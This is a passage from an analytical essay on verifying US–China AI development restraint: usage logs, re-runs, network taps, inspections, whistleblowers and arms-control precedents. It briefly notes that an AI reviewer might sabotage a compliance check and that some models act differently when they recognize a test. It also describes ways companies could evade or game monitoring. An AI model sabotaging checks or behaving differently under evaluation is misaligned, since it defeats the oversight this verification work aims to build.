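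Export controls are a poor test of mutual restraint because they limited only one side. Chinese companies have stayed only months behind despite having far less compute, but this may not support Barnett, because they could also learn from American models that kept improving. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, though that figure comes from the model's assumptions rather than measurement. If both sides slowed down, the follower would have less to learn from the leader, so hidden progress might slow more than it did in China.

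DeepSeek published its methods, but a company trying to get around a promise would have every reason to keep such methods secret.

### The cost of waiting

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that if governments put off restraint, caps may become much harder to enforce and check, even if every government wants them later. By then, developers will need less compute to build a dangerous model, and they may have learned to train one across many small sites. More chips will also have spread to places where nobody tracks them.

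Some of these changes would be easier to undo than others. A government that refuses inspections could later allow them. Finding chips that have already spread would be difficult, and Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method.

Inspectors' work would change most if somebody trained a dangerous model. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it, so inspectors who had been watching large training runs would have to look for much smaller groups of chips. Developers also have no reliable way to prove to a rival that they have deleted every copy of a model, because training leaves many copies on different machines.

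Barnett admits that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. How urgent this is depends partly on how much of the measured improvement in software requires ever larger training runs. If much of it does, small clusters will become dangerous more slowly than the usual estimates imply. This does not affect the danger from a finished model, because running one takes few chips.

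In the earlier example, the longer rivals wait to agree on a cap, the lower they must set it to get the same protection. If software improves twofold a year, rivals that wait two years must set the cap 4 times lower to get the same ten years of protection. If software improves tenfold a year, they must set it 100 times lower to get the same three years. Inspectors would then have to find clusters of 100 chips, which fit in 13 servers, instead of the clusters of 10,000 they would have to find today.

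## What could make research and internal use visible?

A rival can roughly count a company's chips from satellite images and sales figures. It usually can't learn what the chips did, or what the researchers worked on, unless the company gives someone access. Proposed checks range from publishing a summary of how the company used its computing power to letting foreign inspectors read its staff's messages. Checks that rely on people could start fairly soon, but most that rely on new hardware would not yet stop a determined state from cheating.

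*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into four questions. Did the company make its declared models and outputs in the way it describes? Do the models have the properties it claims? Does the declared work account for everything its known data centers did? Does it have chips that outsiders don't know about? The last question is mostly a matter for chip tracking and intelligence agencies, but access to the company can help answer the others. Baker and colleagues considered only work that uses thousands of chips for months, so even a perfect version of their scheme could miss the eight-chip experiments behind many new methods.

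### Usage records

The lightest check is a company's own report on how it used its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes one in detail. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also records the code and datasets. For inference it records which model ran and whether the output fed back into training. It then converts the chip-hours to a common unit and uses AI to help sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. About every two weeks it publishes the totals, with short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as harmless. An outside auditor checks the report.

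Such a report tests a claim about how a company divides its compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, a racing company spends 66 percent of its compute on improving capabilities and 19 percent on serving customers. After it restrains itself, the figures are 20 and 51 percent. Satellite images would show the same busy data centers in both cases. Reports every two weeks would also cut the detection lag, which was 113 days for METR's review of Anthropic's models.

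Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies were under strong pressure to misreport. If that means 6 percent of all a company's compute, a company with a cap of 15 percent on capabilities research could secretly use 21 percent. If research effort rises with the square root of compute, as Cotra assumed, the company's research would go about 18 percent faster than the cap allows. A rival might tolerate that. But for a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6 percent is 60,000, more than enough to continue a project it had promised to end. Usage records are therefore better suited to promises about the overall pace of research than about a particular line of it.

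Lifland argues that almost every proposal milder than switching off the chips needs records like these. The records were still only a proposal in November 2026. The company also writes the first draft of its own records, and *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

Export controls might supply some records sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for checks that could be in place within about a year. Different checks would establish where exported chips are, who is using them, and whether they are being used for a prohibited purpose. The US Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help monitor a future agreement. As part of export controls, though, they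 would let the US government learn about foreign users of American chips without the Chinese government learning anything about OpenAI.

### Re-running samples of logged work

An auditor can test a log by repeating some of the work. During a training run, the company saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code it used in between. The auditor picks an interval at random, starts from the copy saved at its beginning, runs the same code on the same data, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. For inference, the auditor feeds a logged question to the declared model and compares its answer with the logged one. A match is good evidence that the company did the logged work with that model.

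An auditor needs only a small sample to detect large-scale cheating. Suppose a company has falsified 5 percent of its log entries, all of equal size. An auditor who repeats 59 entries has a 95 percent chance of including at least one false one (1 − 0.95^59). If the company has falsified only 0.1 percent, the auditor has to repeat about 3,000. At a company with a million H100s, 0.1 percent represents the work of 1,000 chips, about as many as a typical innovation would need in 2028 on Barnett's trend.

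The comparison is complicated because AI chips do not always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a calculation. If the auditor requires an exact match, honest companies will set off false alarms, but a wide margin gives dishonest companies some room to cheat. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control these differences, but they list detecting code and data designed to pass such a test as an unsolved problem.

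Re-running a sample of a company's work requires its model, code and data, which no company would hand to a rival. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, therefore proposes a data center that both countries have inspected and neither controls alone. The data center would repeat the sampled work using the company's files and release only the verdict.

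Another option is cryptography, which lets one actor run agreed code on private data and another check the result without seeing that data, as Lawfare explains. For example, a *zero-knowledge proof* could show that an answer came from a permitted model while keeping the model secret.

Neither method can detect work that the company leaves out of its log. A company could log a million answers to customers, prove each one genuine, and still train a secret model on other chips in the same building.

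### Network taps, power sensors and the chips themselves

To confirm that the log leaves no work out, an auditor has to compare it with an independent measure of everything the site did. When many chips work on one model, they constantly exchange data, and a device on the cables between them can copy the traffic or record a *fingerprint* of it, a short code computed from the data that changes if the data is altered. Later, when the company shows its log, the auditor checks that the logged work would have produced the same fingerprints.

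Rivals would have to trust the recording device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), from a machine-learning conference in Seoul, describes a way to fingerprint all the data entering or leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. This removes one obstacle, since Washington and Beijing would each worry about a chip designed in the other's country. Baker and colleagues note that some taps could be added to existing chips. The strongest versions would need redesigned equipment around them, and nobody had yet shown how to prove from the traffic alone that a cluster ran only the declared work.

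Power meters and other sensors provide a cruder total. An auditor estimates how much computing the site could have done with the electricity it used, then subtracts the work in the log. The result depends on how efficiently the chips were running, which is hard to know from outside. If the estimate for a site with 100,000 chips is accurate to 5 percent, the work of 5,000 chips could go unexplained.

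The most revealing option is for each chip to keep a protected record of its activity. Many computers already use *secure boot*, which lets a machine start only with approved software, and some AI chips have *Confidential Computing*, which shields data during processing. Engineers could extend these features to make chips produce signed statements about the programs they have run. Baker and colleagues think this option could eventually leave the smallest margin for error. It is also the hardest to secure, because the supplier might have built in a flaw, and companies might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

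The Oxford Martin report concludes that, even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, states could verify many agreements about data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its preferred scheme combines simple, single-purpose monitoring devices in ordinary data centers with the jointly inspected data center. Baker and colleagues are also optimistic about the long run, because they found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But they expect that states could get around both the chip-based checks and the external devices until engineers make substantial progress.

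Both reports date from July 2025. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that a small group of engineers was building such technology in August 2026. On December 1, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims expertise, judged in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools were still not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably have to shut down data centers and rely on inspectors and satellites, and better tools would later let the data centers restart. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, "a few years" could be too late.

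### Training or inference?

Many proposals depend on distinguishing training from inference. Rivals could agree to stop training stronger models while still selling access to the ones they have, which would be far cheaper than shutting down data centers. But a company that says it is doing only inference might be lying, and as MIRI points out, the same chips can do both.

Large training runs keep many chips working in sync for weeks, while demand for inference rises and falls with customer use. In 2026 Rahman and Tajdari built a program that tells training from other work using only readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, taken once a second. It was right 98.2 percent of the time when the operator acted in good faith. But an operator can falsify these readings, because they come from software it controls. Even with an honest operator, a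 data center that ran 10,000 inference jobs a day would get 180 false alarms daily if the program mistook 1.8 percent of those jobs for training.

Reinforcement learning makes it hard to tell training from inference. SemiAnalysis describes a process with three parts. A generator uses the current model to attempt a set of problems, which is ordinary inference. An environment then scores each attempt, for example by running the model's code. A trainer uses the scores to adjust the model, and the generator starts again with the improved version. Producing the attempts can take most of the computing. In a hypothetical cluster where 90,000 chips write answers and 10,000 adjust the model, a monitor that samples chips at random would see inference nine times out of ten, even though the whole cluster is training a new model.

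A good log would record that the answers went into training, and Dean and Larsen's scheme has an entry for this, but the auditor would still have to confirm the entry. The 90,000 chips could even be in another building or country, where they would appear to be serving a large customer.

Automated research creates a similar difficulty. When a finished model designs an experiment or writes training code, it is performing inference, so a company could truthfully say that a data center did only inference even if AI agents there were planning the next model. To catch this, an auditor would need to know what the model was asked to do. Scher suggests that automated classifiers could read the instructions and answers and flag AI research. Companies already screen for other prohibited uses this way, and Scher thinks adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening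 covers everything would be much harder.

*Inference-only verification* has nonetheless become popular among people working on these checks. It aims to show that the monitored chips run only permitted models. To do so, it combines either sampled re-runs or zero-knowledge proofs with some way of accounting for undeclared work. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan proposes building it first and adding checks on training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that it is useful but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into it.

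The two approaches suit different agreements. Checks that allow only inference can support a coordinated pause on training. They cannot verify a promise to train more slowly or to stay below a certain size, because any training would count as a breach. *Training verification*, which Lui defines as checking that training stays within agreed limits, is arguably harder but would let some training continue. That matters a great deal for reciprocal restraint, which starts with small steps. If engineers built only the inference checks, rivals ready to cut their training by a fifth would have no way to confirm the cuts, and would have to choose between stopping training entirely and agreeing to no limits.

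Aggregate compute figures alone would not solve the problem either. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that figures such as the total compute used to train a model, or the split between training and inference, reveal little about whether a state is secretly developing AI. A company could use 10 percent of its compute for training every month and train anything with it.

### An approved list of methods

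MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require developers to report any training run above 10^22 operations and submit the code. Inspectors, probably using automated tools, would compare the code with a list of approved techniques. The list would initially include all the major known methods, so a technique missing from it would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

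The threshold of 10^22 operations is low. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would reach it in about five weeks, and the largest runs today use about 10,000 times as many operations. Even so, about two-thirds of the innovations in Barnett's study needed fewer operations than this for their experiments, so researchers could usually discover a method without crossing the threshold.

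The list would instead make it hard to benefit from the discovery. This is a serious restriction if Gundlach and colleagues are right about how gains grow with scale. At the rate they measured, the Transformer's advantage over the older design would grow 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in operations, or a further 33-fold between 10^22 and 10^26 operations. A company that secretly found something equally good, but could use it only in small runs, would miss that growth. Methods that help equally at every size would lose much less of their value under the list.

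Data is a bigger gap, because a company could train with an approved method on much better text or exercises. The small-scale experiment on pretraining suggests that better data has helped more than better recipes. Scher proposes that inspectors also review training data, for example to enforce a limit on text written by AI. But methods for proving which data went into a model are not ready, and nobody has agreed on what would count as a forbidden improvement. The list of approved methods also doesn't affect chips outside the monitoring system.

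The general problem is deciding what to forbid. In November 2025 a MIRI researcher admitted that the group did not yet have a good working definition of the "restricted research" that its treaty would ban. Scher's June 2026 study of how to verify such a ban leaves open which research the ban should cover. Dean and Larsen have the same trouble defining "capabilities" research and acknowledge many borderline cases. For instance, a technique that makes a model cheaper to run might serve customers and speed up automated researchers equally well. Without a definition, two honest inspectors could read the same code and disagree about whether a company had broken its promise.

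### Testing the result instead

Rivals could avoid some of these arguments by limiting what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Larger training runs, better algorithms and better data all lower perplexity, so a limit on it would cover the hidden inputs to pretraining without anyone having to inspect them.

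Pachocki listed several difficulties, including that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that a company could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter "Z" would predict ordinary English badly but could still be extremely capable. They would welcome a limit on perplexity but prefer other ways to slow progress.

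Scher discusses a broader version, in which outsiders regularly test models for unexplained improvements. If a company has promised to freeze its chips and its research, a sudden jump in its scores suggests that it has broken one of those promises. The method needs little access beyond the models themselves, but it fails if the company keeps a model secret. Researchers are also poor at predicting how much a given input should raise a model's scores, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test, so a surprising score is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a breach.

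### Auditors, interviews and whistleblowers

Scher catalogs 28 measures that could help enforce limits on research, and many of those that rely on people have precedents. Since 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant. An AI company could similarly host auditors, who would watch daily work, read project plans and check that a company that had promised only to sell existing models was not building new ones.

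The company could register its research plans before an auditor arrives. Scher thinks this would mostly prevent accidental breaches, but it would also make it harder for a cheater to claim that it misunderstood the rules if an auditor found an unregistered project. Registration resembles the advance notice in Osgood's scheme, because a rival would know beforehand what to look for.

Automated reviewers could scan more code than auditors could read themselves. They would also scan experiment logs and documents, and would report only suspected breaches, not the surrounding secrets. Software companies already use AI to scan code for bugs. But inspectors would have to make sure the review happened every time and that nobody had fooled the reviewer. A reviewer that is itself an advanced AI might try to sabotage the check.

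Inspectors could interview researchers about their work. They might ask a researcher what they did last month, then compare the answer with colleagues' accounts and the company's records. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at facilities. Baker and colleagues regard interviews as simple and well precedented but of uncertain value, since the outcome depends on how well people lie. Polygraphs would not remove that uncertainty. The CIA and the National Security Agency require them for their staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Even weak evidence could help an inspector decide where to look next.

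Whistleblower programs are the least intrusive option because nobody has to enter the company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would add secure, anonymous channels and offers of asylum for informants and their families. Whistleblowers can also reveal projects that no inspector suspected, which log checks and audits of declared companies cannot do.

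Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. If each member has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting the project, the chance of exposure is 64 percent with 50 members but only 10 percent with five. If AI agents replaced the other 45 people, they would be unlikely to contact a foreign inspector. The agents would leave logs, and Scher notes that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But an inspector would need to know where the agents are running to monitor them or read their logs.

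Scher expects that if governments made the research a crime, most people and investors would leave it, and total effort might fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Scher calls this figure speculative. The estimate assumes a treaty with criminal penalties, so it is of little help to companies exchanging voluntary steps, whose researchers could legally continue.

Baker and colleagues, like Scher, consider whistleblower programs and interviews among the easiest checks to introduce. Companies could also begin hosting auditors without new technology, as METR's weeks at Anthropic showed. But no comparable arrangement lets American auditors work at DeepSeek or Chinese auditors work at OpenAI.

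### Measuring how much of the research AI does

Checking a company's promise to limit automated research requires different evidence, because the same people may stay on the same projects while AI does more of the work. Chan and colleagues propose 14 kinds of metric for measuring research automation, several of which would inform a rival.

Data on how researchers spend their time could make a company's internal use of AI more visible. As models take over programming, people spend less time writing code and more time choosing experiments and checking the results. Suppose the average researcher at a company spent half the week writing code last year and a tenth of it this year. A rival could infer that AI had taken over much of the programming, but not that the company was progressing five times as fast, because checking bad code can take as long as writing it. Chan and colleagues suggest that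 outside organizations develop time-tracking software to collect this information.

Another measure is the *capital share*, the part of research spending that goes to computing and other capital instead of people. Suppose a company spends $4 billion on research computing and $1 billion on researchers, so its capital share is 80 percent. If computing rises to $9 billion and spending on researchers stays the same, the share becomes 90 percent. Automation could explain the change, but so could one very large training run or a rise in the price of chips.

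A breakdown of how a company uses its compute would help to separate these explanations. Compute used for a big training run would be counted as training, while compute used for running AI researchers would be counted as internal inference. Headcount would also help, since a company that runs many more experiments with the same number of people has probably automated some of the work. Outsiders can already estimate headcount and the broad uses of compute from public sources, though not well enough to notice a small change.

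Companies could also report which important decisions they leave to AI and which actions AI agents may take without asking a person. A list of permissions is useful to a rival because it is concrete. For example, if the list forbids agents to start training runs, an auditor can search the logs for runs that agents started.

The metrics would be most useful together. If a company stopped using its newest models for research, its internal inference would probably fall and its staff would probably spend more time programming. The company could easily falsify one number, but it would be harder to keep false time records, computing logs and accounts consistent for months. None of these metrics would show what the research was about or how good it was, so a company could appear to comply on all of them while a few people worked on an exceptional idea.

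Chan and colleagues expect companies to regard some of this as sensitive. They suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that sharing industry-wide technical metrics would not shift the balance between the United States and China. But totals can hide a cheater. Suppose five companies of equal size each devote 20 percent of their compute to internal AI use, and one of them doubles its share to 40 percent. The industry average rises only to 24 percent, which an observer could easily mistake for ordinary growth.

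In March 2026 these metrics were still recommendations. METR later examined some similar data at Anthropic but could not estimate the company's speed-up precisely. Regular figures from several companies might support a better estimate, but a rival should expect them to show a large change in direction more reliably than a precise rate.

### Opening the whole laboratory

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, think governments could get much better evidence without waiting for new technology. In their August 2026 AI Frontiers article, they propose *whole-lab inspection*, in which American inspectors would work inside leading Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones.

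The inspectors would begin with records that the companies already keep. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data, and save logs of their experiments and computing jobs. Inspectors would get read-only access to these records, along with the code, internal messages and measurements from the chips. AI agents would search the material for possible breaches and pass suspicious cases to people. Inspectors would also walk through offices and data centers, examine equipment and question staff.

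To enforce a limit on automated research, inspectors would start with the jobs that used the most compute and check whether each was meant to improve AI. They could measure how much compute went to internal inference, limit how long agents worked without supervision, and confirm that no agent could start a training run or approve a release. For post-training, they could compare a model's abilities before and after, and check whether the training exercises covered programming, medicine or something else. An agreement could then allow training for safety or medicine while restricting other training.

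Inspectors with this much access could see something of every hidden input.

| Hidden input | What inspectors could examine | What could remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Code and experiment logs | Whether a new method will work at a larger scale |
| Data | Training sets and practice environments | How much the data improves the model |
| Use of compute | Job records and measurements from the chips | Work on chips the company has not declared |
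| Internal deployment | Agents' logs and spending on internal inference | How much the model speeds up research |
| Researchers' work | Messages, work records and interviews | Ideas discussed away from the company's systems |

METR's stay at Anthropic suggests that inspectors would do best with narrow factual questions. METR was trying to measure and explain the pace of progress, and the evidence could be read in several ways. It would be easier to establish whether the company had trained a model above an agreed size. Such a training run would occupy many chips for weeks and appear in logs, budgets and messages, and dozens of people would probably know about it. A breach that used eight chips for a weekend would be much harder to find among thousands of legitimate experiments.

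Choussat and Khoja may also rely too much on existing company records, which can have gaps like the one METR found at OpenAI. Once a company knows that a rival is reading its messages, some employees will presumably write less down. Inspectors who found nothing in the records would learn little unless they had first established that the records were complete.

The proposal also depends on strong assumptions about undeclared companies and sites. Choussat and Khoja argue that so few firms make advanced chips that the United States and China could confidently measure how many exist. They would require chipmakers to hand over production and sales records. They would then subtract the chips in declared projects from the total and use satellite images and electricity data to look for the rest. But estimates of Huawei's output differ fourfold and the number of smuggled chips is uncertain, so the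 count could be off by enough chips to supply a secret project.

In discussing the AI Frontiers proposal, Choussat and Khoja would treat a country's refusal of inspection as a warning. They compare this to how states handle nuclear enrichment. Enrichment plants are very hard to hide, and if one is found and its owner keeps inspectors out, other states apply pressure that can extend to destroying it. Similarly, refusal alone would give a rival grounds to act, even if it did not know what a closed AI site was doing. This could discourage a country from keeping a known data center closed, but it would not help with sites the rival has not found. It also relies on a threat of sabotage, which is very different from the small, voluntary steps of reciprocal restraint.

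Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, which shows that hostile powers can accept deep inspection. Warheads can be counted, but AI inspectors would have to judge what a piece of code was for, using a definition of forbidden research that MIRI has not managed to write.

Governments could grant this access in stages. A company could first let inspectors read its computing logs, then add experiment records if its rival did the same, and open its code and messages last. The early stages would reveal less, but each would make the next less risky, as Osgood intended. Choussat and Khoja expect a government to introduce inspection at home first, perhaps after a political shock, and then offer it to the other country on equal terms.

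### A paper from both sides

Some Chinese and American experts favor a more gradual approach. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, describes three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

The three names correspond roughly to the checks proposed elsewhere. Auditors, interviews and whole-lab inspection are forms of oversight, where people examine an organization and judge what they find. Zero-knowledge proofs and sampled re-runs fall under proof, and replace some of that judgment with a result either side can check. Network taps, power sensors and secure chips are infrastructure, which builds the check into the data center. Oversight can cover the widest range of questions and is closest to ready, but it exposes the most information. Proof can keep nearly everything beyond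 the agreed claim private, if the claim is precise enough to compute. Infrastructure can help establish that the log is complete, which neither a proof nor a sample can do alone.

Shih and colleagues would first turn a broad goal into a specific claim that somebody can check. "We have slowed automated research" is too vague for any of the three approaches to check. A better claim might be that no model finished after September 1 wrote code for the company's training runs in October. Auditors could search the code and messages for exceptions, re-runs could confirm which model produced a sample of the logged work, and network taps could help show that the log was complete.

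In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong also favors evidence that does not depend on trusting the developer. Dong proposes records that reveal any tampering and show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. But restraint usually means that something did not happen. To prove that, a company has to account for all of its chips, since true statements about some of them are not enough.

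Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and talks with officials and companies. They also discuss how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. AI Frontiers, by contrast, presents inspection as ready whenever politicians want it. The Institute for Progress recommends using the official US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures. Bessent expected the two governments to share testing methods, which could help them compare finished models but would not show what either side's researchers and in-house models were doing in the meantime.

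## Why might states refuse the checks that would work?

Inspectors who could read a company's code and messages would answer most of a rival state's questions about the company's research. But a government that intends to keep its promises might still refuse to let them in, because they would also learn things the rival could use against it. Political scientists call this the *transparency-security trade-off*.

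### A model of inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that arms races are expensive and that both sides would do better to agree on the likely outcome without paying for the weapons. States seldom do so, and the usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A state can ease that fear by allowing inspections, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely allow them.

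In their model, one state could arm and another watches it. In each period, the first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to pay for a weapons effort that may fail. The watching state can offer concessions in return for restraint, or it can attack or build up its own forces. Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict, because inspectors may notice the other side's weak points.

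A deal works only if cheating does not pay. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the watching state notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. The effort costs k and brings the cheater a gain of G if it succeeds. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict, and w is again the weight on the next period. The condition is

w(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ wλG − k

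The right side is the expected profit from cheating. The left side is the most the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance of detection.

Suppose w is 0.95 and the dispute is worth 20 in total. In a conflict, the watching state would get 12 and the other state 6, so a deal saves 2. If the other state had armed successfully, it would get 16, a gain of 10. If each effort to arm costs 0.1 and has a 10 percent chance of success, the watching state has to notice 39 percent of efforts. At a 15 percent chance, it has to notice 64 percent.

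The deal must also be safe for the state that admits inspectors. In the example with a 10 percent chance of success, inspections can raise the watching state's conflict payoff from 12 to at most about 13.1 if a deal is to remain possible. Above that, the watching state would rather exploit what it had learned, so no division of the 20 would satisfy both sides. The states will fail to agree if the deal needs more inspection than this limit allows.

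In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. This result depends on the assumption that a state achieves little in a single period. That assumption would be less plausible if a company's AI models could greatly speed up its research before anyone responded.

### Iraq, battleships and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations. One involved Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but planned to resume them after sanctions ended. Iraq still obstructed inspectors, and records of Saddam Hussein's meetings suggest that he feared for his own safety. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that hid the weapons programs also guarded Saddam, so inspectors who questioned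 its staff could learn how to reach him.

American officials took Iraq's obstruction of UN inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons, and the mistake contributed to the war in 2003. This counts against Choussat and Khoja's suggestion that governments treat a refusal of AI inspections as a warning. A government might refuse because it has a secret project, or because its AI companies also work for its intelligence agencies.

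Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but could not agree on limits for armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspections were "clearly unnecessary" for counting them. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors to judge how quickly a country could turn civilians into soldiers or airliners into bombers. France wanted such inspections, but Britain opposed them, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want France, which relied on a British guarantee, to find out. An AI developer that is weaker than its rivals believe would have a similar reason to keep inspectors away.

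During the Cold War, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to check compliance with a ban on medium-range missiles. It later decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. Negotiators then narrowed access to production plants and found a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a plant was banned without revealing the design of other missiles. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987. Building a similar device for AI research would first require a working definition of forbidden research.

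The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This share shows that the trade-off arises in important disputes, but not that it caused that much spending. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and domestic politics also affected many of the negotiations.

### Which AI inputs are hardest to inspect?

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, compare technologies by their *distinguishability*, or how easily inspectors can tell military use from civilian use, and their *integration*, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies this comparison to AI.

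Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies. States almost never agreed to limit the ones that were widely used and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyberweapons. The military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of a country's forces, and many states have accepted inspections.

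A technology can become easier or harder to limit by agreement. In 1964 the Soviet Union launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and looked quite different from space rockets, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better surveillance satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasize the change in the missiles themselves. Spacecraft became harder to limit. Three rounds of talks on antisatellite weapons failed as civilian and military spacecraft grew more alike and more useful.

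To check restraint on AI, an observer has to tell permitted work from forbidden work, whether or not either is military. By that test, the main inputs would compare roughly as follows.

| Promise covers | Distinguishability | Integration | What inspectors might also learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Fairly high at large sites | High | Spare capacity and supply problems |
| What the chips do | Low | High | Commercial and military work on the same machines |
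| Algorithms | Low | High | The methods themselves |
| Internal deployment | Low | High | Research plans and security measures |

States have the most reason to refuse inspections of algorithms, because an inspector who reads a new training method can take it home and use it, whereas counting warheads does not teach an inspector how to build one. Companies could make internal deployment easier to inspect by running their research models in separate data centers, much as missiles became easier to limit when they moved into silos. This would also keep inspectors away from work for military customers.

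Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail because of the trade-off. They suggest limiting harmful behavior instead, because other states can observe its effects. This works poorly for research, where the observable effect may be a finished model that gives its owner the lead.

### How suspicion can grow

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, each wants data on the other's chips, networks and workloads. That data could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Even totals reported at regular intervals could reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, especially if a rival stored the totals and analyzed them later with better AI.

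A government that fears this kind of spying will restrict the data it provides. The other side is then less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement point to the uncertainty and demand stronger proof, which requires more access. That demand increases the original fear of spying, and the cycle repeats.

Better monitoring technology does not necessarily make states more willing to accept checks, because an AI system that can find a hidden training run can also find other secrets in the same data. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warned that technologies that improve monitoring, such as small satellites and AI, do not always make arms control easier.

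Daley explains how talks can fail even when both sides want an agreement, but the cycle is not inevitable. In the missile talks of the 1980s, negotiators eventually asked for less access than they had at first. The United States also reduced its demands during the nuclear test-ban talks. Both examples suggest that a narrower question or a better instrument can reduce suspicion.

Daley would therefore make monitoring *filterable*, so that it reveals little beyond whether a party complied and the inspected party can check what information leaves the site. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach works against a determined state. Daley also wants the two sides to test monitoring tools together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the monitoring of nuclear tests, but it took them two decades.

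### Do the secrets leak anyway?

Choussat and Khoja think inspections would do companies little harm, because states can already steal the companies' secrets. In the AI Frontiers article, they write that foreign auditors' access "wouldn't represent much of a change from the status quo".

This cannot be true of every secret. A rival would need inspectors only if its spies missed some things, and the inspectors would then reveal those things. The argument works best for methods that spies usually obtain within a few months, even though they could never prove that a company had stopped its research. A company that admitted inspectors would then lose only those months of secrecy. Two countries that had both slowed down might accept that loss, but a company counting on the months to sell a better model might not. Anthropic's redactions in METR's public report suggest that the company did not think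 the redacted details had already leaked.

Besides a company's methods, inspectors would see how it protects its network, which staff might be open to bribery, and what work it does for the military. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if a rival refuses inspections, a country could poison the rival's training data or damage its chips with a cyberattack. Inspectors who had worked inside the company would know how to do both. This is the danger in Coe and Vaynman's model, where inspections make conflict more attractive to the side that inspects.

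Choussat and Khoja's main precedent, the American and Russian inspections of each other's warheads, has also ended. New START, the last treaty that provided for them, expired on February 5, 2026. According to Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, this removed the last binding transparency framework for the two countries' strategic forces. Old warhead counts soon lose their value, but if an AI agreement expired, a country would keep any training methods it had learned under it.

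### Kennedy, Khrushchev and the tests they could not see

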